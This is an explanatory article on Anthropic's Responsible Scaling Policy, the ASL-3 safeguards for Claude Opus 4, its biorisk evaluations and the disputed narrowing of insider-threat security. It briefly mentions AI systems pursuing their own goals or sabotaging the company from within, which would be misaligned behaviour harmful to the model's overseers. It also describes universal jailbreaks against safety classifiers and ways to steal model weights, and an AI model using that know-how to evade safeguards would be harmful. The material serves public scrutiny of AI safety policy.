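# Claude Opus 4, the ASL-3 safeguards, and the disputes over changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

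## How Anthropic's policy worked before Claude Opus 4

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary policy of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. It sets out how Anthropic tests its most capable models for dangerous abilities, and which safeguards the company promises to have ready before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. The first version took effect in September 2023.

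On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological or other mass-casualty weapons. Seven weeks before the release, Anthropic had recorded that a promise about the next level up had ended, and eight days before it, the company had narrowed ASL-3's security requirements. Both changes raised the question of how far a company can bind itself with rules that it writes and edits. Version 2.2 of the policy was in force on the day of the release. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect that July.

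### Safety levels and thresholds

An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a numbered set of safeguards. Anthropic (2023) modelled these levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level has a Deployment Standard, which covers misuse of a deployed model, and a Security Standard, which covers theft of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it without the developer's safeguards. Before Claude Opus 4, every Anthropic model was at ASL-2, where the security goal is only to stop most opportunistic attackers.

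A Capability Threshold is a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it, or once Anthropic can no longer show that the model falls short of it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has four, two of which concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic defines this help as uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than with what they could have found online in 2023. It assumes the attackers have money and up to a year but no specialist knowledge. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that the comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it could substantially advance the weapons work of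 a moderately resourced state programme. As a working test, Anthropic asks whether the model could raise a team with the skills of new biology PhDs to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons team.

The other two thresholds concern AI research itself. A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it could take over the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. It reaches AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up AI progress, which Anthropic defines as two years of growth in effective training compute within one year. Anthropic estimates that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year on average from 2018 to 2024, so the threshold is growth of 35 squared, or roughly a thousandfold, in one year.

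CBRN-3 requires both ASL-3 standards, while AI R&D-4 requires only the ASL-3 Security Standard and a written case that Anthropic has identified and reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards, but version 2.2 includes only a plan to describe them later.

To meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, Anthropic must map the ways someone could misuse the model, build several layers of defence, find and fix breaches quickly, and keep monitoring the system. It must also attack its own system and show that realistic adversaries are highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from it. Anthropic does not specify a pass mark for this exercise, or how many hours and what level of access the testers should get.

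The ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to stop criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, and some of Anthropic's own employees. The May 2025 change concerned which employees it covers. State programmes that single out Anthropic are out of scope, as are about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expected 5 to 10 per cent of its staff to work on meeting the standard.

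### From test to safeguards

The procedure begins with a quick check of whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one Anthropic tested in full. A model meets that description if its performance on risk-relevant tests has improved at least as much as it would have from a fourfold increase in training compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated. A model that meets neither condition needs no further testing, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, can still order a full assessment.

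In the full assessment, Anthropic has to show that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold even after the kinds of improvements a moderately resourced outsider could make. It must set out the plausible routes to harm and run tests along them. Training a model to refuse would not stop people who steal it or jailbreak it (trick it past its safeguards), so the testers have to use versions without that training. They must also try hard to draw out what the model can do, and estimate how far its results might improve before the next round of testing.

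If Anthropic can make this case, the model stays at ASL-2. Otherwise, Anthropic must act as though the model had crossed the threshold. In a footnote, Anthropic allows for a "substantial period" in which it cannot rule out the danger even though the model is not demonstrably close to a threshold. Anthropic would later release Claude Opus 4 under this provision.

Anthropic then does two things in parallel. It puts the Required Safeguards in place and writes a report arguing that they meet the standard. It also tests the model against the next set of thresholds to confirm that ASL-3 is enough. It may release the model or train stronger ones only after it has done both.

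If the safeguards were not ready in time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network, provided these gave the same level of assurance as the full standard. Failing that, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model from service or, if the problem was security, to delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 Security Standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need such steps rarely, given how many interim measures were available. The policy's text seems to support that expectation, since the steps applied only if the same two officials had not approved adequate interim measures.

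### Who decides, and who can change the rules

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also make the final call on whether a model is safely below a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer with the October 2024 rewrite, according to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). Before going ahead, the two must share their decision and the evidence with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's management, but neither body has to approve the decision at that point. Where the policy's wording is unintentionally ambiguous, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what it means until the next update.

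The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could not veto them. Anthropic had to update the public text before a change took effect and record the differences in a changelog. There was no notice period, so Anthropic could publish a change on the day it took effect.

Under a footnote in the October 2024 policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer, even an ordinary competitor, passed a threshold or was about to without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and press the US government for regulation. Version 1.0 had a much narrower escape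 clause, meant for an extreme emergency such as one involving a rogue state, and Anthropic promised to loosen the rules only in consultation with governments. In that version, Anthropic also refused to count other companies' models when measuring the risk of its own, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Anthropic set one regular outside check on this discretion. About once a year, it would commission a third party to review whether it had followed the main procedural commitments. The review did not cover whether the decisions were sound, so a poorly judged release that went through every step would pass.

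### The October 2024 rewrite

Most of this system dates from version 2.0 of the policy. Anthropic's (2026) version history has four entries up to the release of Claude Opus 4.

| Version | In effect from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Rewrite of thresholds, testing and safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds; end of the promise to define the next level in advance |
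| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fewer insiders within the ASL-3 Security Standard |

Version 1.0 used "ASL" for both models and safeguards, so Anthropic could refer to "an ASL-3 model". Since version 2.0, the term has covered only safeguards. This was partly a clarification, since a footnote in version 1.0 already gave safeguards as the primary meaning. The change also let Anthropic attach one standard to a given ability without the other, as it does for AI R&D-4.

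The change to autonomous replication was larger. Under version 1.0, a model became ASL-3 if it passed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) turned that trigger into a checkpoint, which leads to more testing and faster preparation but does not by itself require ASL-3. Anthropic explained that the original trigger was a stopgap while it worked out the threats, and that it no longer thought such abilities, at that level, were dangerous enough to need ASL-3. The same version added a threshold for automated AI research, which is much harder to reach.

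Anthropic also gave up fixed tests. Under version 1.0, a test result could halt training. If Anthropic then decided that the test had been too cautious, it had to write new tests and get the board to approve the revised policy before training resumed. Under version 2.0, Anthropic must instead make an affirmative case that the model is far enough from the threshold. This puts a stricter burden of proof on Anthropic but gives it more freedom in what evidence it uses. Anthropic argued that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

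With the rewrite Anthropic published a review of its first year and admitted four shortfalls:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit.
- It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, which on one reading it had to do.
- Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
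- The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin that version 1.0 called for, equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed to track its own compliance better and make its rules more flexible. For two of the four, more flexibility meant relaxing the rule it had failed to meet. Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six and removed the sixfold margin.

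### AI Lab Watch's criticism

Zach Stein-Perlman was one of the closest outside readers of the new text. He ran AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on what they were doing about safety. He launched the site in April 2024 and described it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". According to a notice on the site, he stopped maintaining it in September 2025.

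In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Stein-Perlman accepted that nobody can specify the right safeguards far in advance, and he praised Anthropic for publishing its non-binding plans for ASL-3. But he objected that a policy without specifics depends entirely on its procedure, and that Anthropic's procedure amounted to little more than "CEO and RSO decide". He therefore thought the policy failed what he called the LeCun test, which is whether a policy would still keep people safe if adopted by a company whose leaders did not believe in the danger. The test is named after Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of catastrophic AI risk. Stein-Perlman wanted strong outside auditing to make up for the lack of specifics.

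An Anthropic employee replied that no third party could currently carry out such an audit, which made it "a fabricated option". The obvious candidate was METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and whose framework had inspired the RSP. A METR staff member partly disputed the employee's claim, writing that METR lacked the capacity to serve every company at short notice, but that getting companies to share access and information was the bigger obstacle.

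Stein-Perlman did not believe Anthropic's statement that its tests had probably not underestimated its models by much. A member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the rewrite, effectively conceded this, saying that the tests had drawn out significantly less than the models could do, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that this hardly mattered. Stein-Perlman had already accepted the second point. The two also argued over the word "routinely", because Anthropic had promised to check routinely whether six months had passed but had not said how often. It could check at five and a half months and again at seven and a half, and comply with the text even though the full assessment came late. The employee saw no problem with this. Stein-Perlman did not really expect Anthropic to exploit the gap, but he objected that outsiders could not state plainly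 what the company had committed to.

Stein-Perlman withdrew two criticisms. He had called the new security standard too vague, but another commenter pointed out that it was more exact than the old one about which attackers it covered. His more serious criticism was that Anthropic had misdescribed its own autonomy threshold, by treating a score that made a model ASL-3 under version 1.0 as a mere early warning. A commenter checked the text and found that the threshold referred to a whole class of tasks, each taking an expert two to eight hours, and that the five in Anthropic's test were only a sample. Anthropic had therefore not changed the threshold, and Stein-Perlman apologised. But the test was a poor early warning, because a model that can do exactly half of such tasks will pass two or fewer of any five about half the time. Careful readers needed a long exchange to establish what the old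 threshold was, which lends some support to Anthropic's complaint about fixed tests, though clearer drafting would have been another remedy.

The rewrite also came shortly before a model release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* dates that model to 22 October 2024, seven days after version 2.0 took effect, so outsiders had a week to read the looser rules before the model went on sale. The dates do not show that the model needed those rules. Anthropic reported that it had tested the model for catastrophic risks and that ASL-2 remained appropriate, and the American and British AI Safety Institutes also tested it before release. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* lists biology, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour among the risks covered. Since Anthropic allows about a month for a full assessment, much of this testing probably took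 place under version 1.0.

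## The decision to activate ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, and how observers judged it

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 passed CBRN-3, the threshold for helping novices make weapons of mass destruction, but could not rule it out. It therefore released the model under both ASL-3 standards as a "precautionary, provisional action". It ruled out any need for ASL-4 for Opus 4 and left Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, at ASL-2.

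Jared Kaplan, who made the decision with the chief executive, explained it to TIME magazine in Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said that Opus 4 had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested a novice might be able to make something capable of causing a pandemic. He did not claim to know that the model was dangerous, but said that when the company was unsure, it wanted to "bias towards caution", because one successful attempt could kill millions.

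Anthropic planned to use ASL-3 before it had most of the evidence. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that its next top model would get the stronger protections even if tests had not yet shown a need for them. It wanted to have them ready early and start finding their faults. In its public announcement, Anthropic described the decision as a precaution the policy permits, and said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. But the policy required the protections once Anthropic could not show that the model was safely below CBRN-3.

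### The biological evidence

Of the four kinds of weapon that CBRN covers, Anthropic ran its own tests only for biological weapons. For chemical weapons it relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. For nuclear and radiological weapons it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level results with Anthropic, and Anthropic does not publish them. Almost all the evidence that outsiders can read is therefore about biology.

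The most direct measure of uplift was a planning trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 with the safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group scored 25% on average (± 13 points), the Sonnet 4 group 42% (± 11) and the Opus 4 group 63% (± 13). Anthropic divided each group's score by the control group's and put the uplift at 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Sonnet 3.7 had reached 1.53 times. Every participant still made critical errors.

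Anthropic had decided that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that uplift of five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's measured uplift was 2.53 times, so Anthropic could have cleared the model on that number alone, but it judged the result too close to rule out the danger. The error margins support this caution. The true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3, based on a crude calculation from the extremes of both groups' ranges.

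The upper threshold is harder to defend. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that five times a control score of 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, even a perfect plan would represent an uplift of only four times. Anthropic offered an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg guessed that it meant the gain divided by the assisted score, which would be about 0.6 for Opus 4. On that definition, a raw uplift of 0.8 is equivalent to a fivefold uplift, so it is equally out of reach. The lower threshold corresponds to a score of 70%, so the trial could give cause for concern but could hardly have confirmed that the concern was justified.

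The other tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8 times or less acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Bioweapons knowledge | Match or beat experts on at least 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
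| Virology troubleshooting | Experts' average score of 22.1% | Above | Above |

In the long virology tasks, a model with access to software tools had to complete a multi-step process of design and laboratory planning. The scores in the table come from five attempts. Opus 4 scored above the upper threshold on one task and between the two thresholds on the other, a range where Anthropic's rules call for further evaluation. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days questioning the models, including versions without refusal training. This test had no numerical pass mark. The specialists reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain steps toward a weapon, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

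Anthropic gave little weight to the troubleshooting test, a set of questions on laboratory problems from the non-profit SecureBio, because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts. It called the test "saturated", meaning that it could no longer tell models apart. Ho and Berg thought this label was probably wrong, since the best score by any model at the time was 43.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement. A test can stop being useful for ruling out danger long before models answer every question correctly, and Anthropic's wording did not make that distinction clear.

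The knowledge questions have the opposite problem. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, from June 2025, called the thresholds for both this test and the planning trial "absurd". The complaint has some merit, because a model that answers half of the questions better than specialists with doctorates could greatly help people with basic training while scoring well below the threshold of 27 out of 33. Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand.

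Anthropic had stronger grounds for ruling out ASL-4, though its tests for that were also limited. A single expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days with Opus 4 and found it about as useful for designing new threats as a version of Sonnet 3.7 without refusal training. The models clearly stayed below the lower bar in four of six computational biology exercises. Anthropic also had to check whether Opus 4 could automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and all the Anthropic researchers it surveyed said it could not. Critics disputed whether the company had defined ASL-4 well enough to rule it out.

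### The case for leaving Sonnet 4 at ASL-2

Under the policy, doubt about whether a model is dangerous is a reason to apply safeguards, so even weak evidence of danger was enough to justify ASL-3 for Opus 4. For Sonnet 4, Anthropic needed positive evidence of safety, which is much harder to get from tests like these. Anthropic kept noting that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but AI Lab Watch objected that this does not show Sonnet 4 is safe. Anthropic also had not explained which tests determined the decision, or what most of the thresholds meant.

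Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also doubted that Anthropic could rule out CBRN-3 for Sonnet 4. He argued that the evidence was too weak because models already did much better than expert virologists on some of the best available tests. He questioned how confident the company could be after accounting for an attacker's improvements to the model, as the policy requires.

The published results give these doubts some support. Sonnet 4 scored above the rule-out line on both long virology tasks and tied with Opus 4 on the knowledge questions. Anthropic ran the planning trial with an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was "likely less capable" than the released one. The company planned more testing but did not expect the results to change its decision.

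However, Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4. It helped participants in the planning trial only slightly more than Sonnet 3.7 did, and it did slightly worse on virology troubleshooting. Anthropic's best argument is therefore that Sonnet 4 resembled Sonnet 3.7, which it had already cleared, but that argument depends on the earlier decision having been sound.

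How hard the testers tried also matters more for Sonnet 4, because a low score can reflect poor testing. AI Lab Watch gave an example from AI research tasks, where METR got a score of 0.51 from the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Anthropic got 0.21 from the same model. Anthropic had cautioned that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable, but did not explain the gap. The example suggests that Anthropic's results can fall well short of what a model can do, though it does not concern biology.

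### The safeguards and their limits

Anthropic designed the ASL-3 deployment measures on the assumption that a novice attacker would need detailed help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, and would therefore need a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past the safeguards across many questions. The main defence is a set of Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that read what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of dangerous material in real time. Anthropic wrote down which uses to prohibit and which to allow, had a model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples.

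Slower, more accurate monitoring systems back up the classifiers by looking for attacks after the fact. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks through a bug bounty. When it learns of one, it can generate many variations of the attack and train a new classifier on them in under an hour, although testing and rollout can take days. In an experiment on about 16,000 earlier attack prompts, this method cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Customers with a legitimate need, such as some scientific users, can apply for exemptions from the classifiers.

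The policy requires Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that others could read the standard more strictly. It expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on no more than about one day in every five to ten. This improves on a situation where such jailbreaks were easy to find and widely shared, but it falls well short of preventing access to them.

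Much of the evidence for the classifiers came from earlier versions. In one public challenge, only 4 of the 339 people who got past the first question got through all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed were smaller and aimed to block fewer innocent requests, so they might be less robust. But in automated tests, the new system blocked 98.3% of a set of known attacks, compared with 93.1% for an earlier one. A spokesperson told Perrigo that the bounty had turned up one universal jailbreak by the day of the release, and that Anthropic had then patched it.

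To protect the model's weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company computers run only approved software. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that rate, which gives Anthropic a chance to notice. Anthropic described this control as preliminary. About 5.2% of its staff worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, just inside the range it had expected.

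Anthropic did not intend these protections to stop misuse unrelated to CBRN weapons, jailbreaks that work only on particular questions, or requests for single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Kaplan told Perrigo that the company was trying to block only the most dangerous biological misuses, partly to keep Claude useful to legitimate users. Anthropic also deliberately left targeted state attacks and some insiders outside the scope of its security measures.

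### What outsiders made of the decision

Ho and Berg compared the biological testing of eight AI developers and concluded that it gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. They argued that a model that does badly on questions about laboratory work is probably not much help to an attacker, but a model that does well may not be much help either, because real work also demands manual skill, equipment and materials. High scores therefore neither rule out the danger nor prove it, so a rule that requires safeguards when a company cannot rule out the danger will apply long before anyone can demonstrate it.

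Ho and Berg were less satisfied with how much they could check. Anthropic had reported ten kinds of biological test for Opus 4, against four that OpenAI reported for its o3 and o4-mini models, and had given more detail on each. But it had not published the planning trial's rubric or even the range of possible scores. A rubric for weapons plans could help an attacker, but publishing the range of scores would not be dangerous. Developers have a commercial reason to understate the danger, so Ho and Berg suggested that outside testers might deserve more trust. For Opus 4, Anthropic reached the conclusion that was worse for it commercially, so that suspicion is less relevant there than for Sonnet 4.

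In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the reports on Opus 4, o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a reporting standard that they had helped write and that came out after the reports. For each company's best-documented test, Anthropic at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, OpenAI 11 of 20, and Google 5 of 19. No company gave a sample question, fully described how it drew out the model's abilities, or stated what combination of results would have changed its conclusion.

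On that last point, Reed and colleagues gave Anthropic credit for publishing thresholds for individual tests, but readers still could not tell how it combined the results to reach a decision. STREAM did not cover uplift trials or expert red-teaming, which strongly influenced the Opus 4 decision. The comparison therefore measures how well the companies documented their question-and-answer tests, and provides little evidence about whether activating ASL-3 was right.

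Greenblatt was more worried about the other developers. He thought o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to cross the CBRN-3 threshold, and that their safeguards were much worse. If he was right, an attacker blocked by Anthropic could use another company's model, so the precaution would reduce the overall danger less than it reduced Anthropic's contribution to it. Kaplan hoped for an indirect benefit. He told Perrigo that other companies might follow if Anthropic showed it could restrain itself without losing money. Perrigo noted that the only outside penalty Anthropic faced for breaking its own rules was damage to its reputation.

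### A later test in the laboratory

When Anthropic made its decision, it had almost no evidence about what novices could do with a model in a real laboratory. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), a 2024 pilot with eight people had found no uplift, but the tasks were basic and both groups did well. By then, the company was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with the non-profit Sentinel Bio.

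Both organisations funded a trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. From June to August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They got no instructions on how to do the tasks.

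Participants with AI access could use Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and several OpenAI models, including o3, all without safety classifiers. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the final weeks. Participants could switch between models, so the trial gives no separate result for Opus 4.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and got further through most of the procedures. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for another task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range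 from 0.74 to 2.62.

This result is some reason to think that the planning trial overstated how much Opus 4 would help in practice. People can write a better plan without being able to carry it out, and Anthropic itself had called written trials a much weaker stand-in for real-world conditions. The result also makes it less likely that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold and would be relevant to any decision to remove the safeguards.

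The trial does not show that activating the safeguards was a mistake. So few people in either group finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants had about 156 hours each, far less than the year an attacker has under Anthropic's threshold. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt, since Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and split the process into separate tasks. They warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also does not rule out significant help for novices, since the pooled estimate is compatible with anything from no help to more than a doubling of success on a typical task.

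## The security requirement narrowed eight days before release

The ASL-3 Security Standard has always exempted Anthropic from having to stop some employees who might try to steal a model's weights. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic extended this exemption to more employees by rewriting one footnote. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the attackers the company must guard against, so the change is visible only in the footnote.

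### The old and new wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) took effect on 31 March, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) replaced it about six weeks later. The footnotes compare as follows:

| | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic promises to reduce | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
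| Meaning of "sophisticated" | No definition in the footnote | Has standing access to "systems that process model weights", or can request temporary access |

In version 2.2, whether an insider is "sophisticated" depends on access rather than skill, so an engineer with no talent for theft and no outside backing qualifies if she can request access to the right systems. The new wording also uses "or", so Anthropic can disregard an insider who is either sophisticated or compromised by a state, whereas the old wording required the insider to be both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state.

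Suppose a company has 1,000 employees (the numbers are invented). Fifty have standing access to systems that process the weights, 350 can request temporary access, and 600 can do neither. Under version 2.1, all 1,000 are in scope except any highly sophisticated employees recruited by a foreign government. Under version 2.2, the 400 who have or can request access are out of scope whatever their motives, and so is anyone among the other 600 who is working for a state. If only 50 people could request access, 100 people would be out of scope because of their access, instead of 400.

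Outsiders cannot make this calculation for Anthropic. As Greenblatt pointed out in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), they do not know how many employees could get access, and the policy does not specify which systems "process" weights. He guessed that the phrase covers any way of working with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, which could include a large share of the staff. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans that would have opposite effects on the size of the "can request" group. It intended to replace standing access with temporary access on request, which would put many of the people who work with the weights in that group. It also planned to give researchers tools that do not touch the weights directly, which would make the group smaller.

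The new definitions also overlap. A basic insider, who is still in scope, is someone without access. A sophisticated insider is someone who has standing access or can request temporary access. An engineer who could request access but has not done so fits both.

The footnote changed what Anthropic promised, though the company's controls may have been stronger than that promise. One control it introduced for Opus 4 requires a second person to approve access to the weights, which guards against the employees the security requirement had just stopped covering. But Anthropic no longer had to show that its controls would stop them.

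### Anthropic's reasons and Greenblatt's objections

In its public log of updates, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision". In the changelog, it argued that neither threshold requiring ASL-3 security warrants protection against these insiders. For CBRN-3, the danger is that many people will use a model without its safeguards, which Anthropic thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The relatively few employees capable of theft therefore made little difference to the risk. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

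If theft matters little at either threshold, it matters little whoever the thief is, so this reasoning would also justify dropping the protections against criminals and corporate spies that the standard still requires. The argument is especially awkward for AI R&D-4, because the policy requires protection against theft at that threshold, and Anthropic was now arguing that the dangers there generally do not depend on theft.

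Greenblatt published his objections on 23 May, the day after the release. He thought Anthropic was underrating the risk from theft even where the concern was biological weapons. Someone might steal the model for its commercial value, and it could then spread widely and become more dangerous as people got better at drawing out its abilities. Many people would then be using an unguarded model, which was the outcome Anthropic feared. Anthropic also cannot recall leaked weights, though it can patch a jailbreak. But a thief who wants a commercial advantage has a reason not to share the model, and Greenblatt was "somewhat sympathetic" to the view that security is not very important at CBRN-3.

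Greenblatt's case is stronger for AI research. A model that can do an entry-level researcher's whole job could speed up AI development for whoever has it, including a hostile or less careful developer. He guessed that such a model would make AI research about 1.5 times as fast. ASL-3 security also has to be good enough for every model up to the next AI research threshold, AI R&D-5, which is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. He estimated that Anthropic might not have to provide ASL-4 security until a model made AI research roughly five times as fast.

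He was right about the text. Version 2.2 has no AI research threshold between those two, although a model that reached CBRN-4 first would probably need ASL-4 security anyway. The objection mattered little for Opus 4, because none of the Anthropic researchers surveyed thought it could replace a junior colleague. It became more pressing in February 2026, when Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4 but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

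Greenblatt also doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised criminals while excluding its own engineers from the threats it must guard against, because criminals often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. The text is more favourable to Anthropic than he allowed, because it mentions "insider compromise" only when describing the state programmes that are out of scope. Criminals stay in scope however they get in, so Anthropic still has to stop a gang that takes over an engineer's account. Some controls, such as a physical security key, would stop a remote hacker but not the engineer who holds the key. But many controls work against both, so Anthropic gains less from excluding engineers the more seriously it defends against criminals.

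Greenblatt's last objection was that the change removed a simple test of Anthropic's security. Employees who understand security can ask how easily they could steal the weights themselves. Before 14 May, an engineer who found that it would be easy had grounds to report a possible breach of the policy through its anonymous channel, but after the change that finding was no longer evidence of a breach.

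### Whether Anthropic had met the old requirement

Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had been breaking its own policy before it changed the footnote. The ASL-3 Security Standard applies as soon as Anthropic decides it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, which may be well before release. Anthropic had probably made that decision about Opus 4 before 14 May, since a later decision would have left at most eight days before release. From that decision until 14 May, its security had to meet the old wording, either in full or through interim measures. Greenblatt asked why Anthropic would have changed the wording if its security already met it.

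Greenblatt offered several innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. A late security assessment might have exposed a weakness, which the company covered with temporary measures until the policy changed. Or the company might have made its decision about Opus 4 after 14 May. Greenblatt hoped this last explanation was wrong, because delaying the tests until a lower standard was in force would be especially bad.

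The burden of meeting the old requirement is a plausible motive for the change. A participant in the discussion of his post gave the example of having a second, randomly chosen person inspect all the code and commands that a researcher runs on the weights, which would slow research considerably. Anthropic may have been able to meet the old requirement but thought it a waste of effort, which would fit the reasons in the changelog.

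Anthropic decided early to launch Opus 4 under ASL-3, but that does not show when it formally concluded that it could not rule out CBRN-3. In the changelog, Anthropic explained why it considered the extra protection unnecessary but did not say whether its controls had met the requirement as previously worded. The suspicion is therefore reasonable but unproven.

Three months later, Stein-Perlman (2025), who writes AI Lab Watch, went further in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. He wrote that the exclusion came "just before Anthropic was required to meet the standard" and presumed that the company could not meet the old one, but gave no evidence beyond the timing. Greenblatt had worried that the requirement was already in force when Anthropic made the change, whereas Stein-Perlman's account has it beginning afterward. If so, Anthropic weakened the standard before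 it applied and broke no rule.

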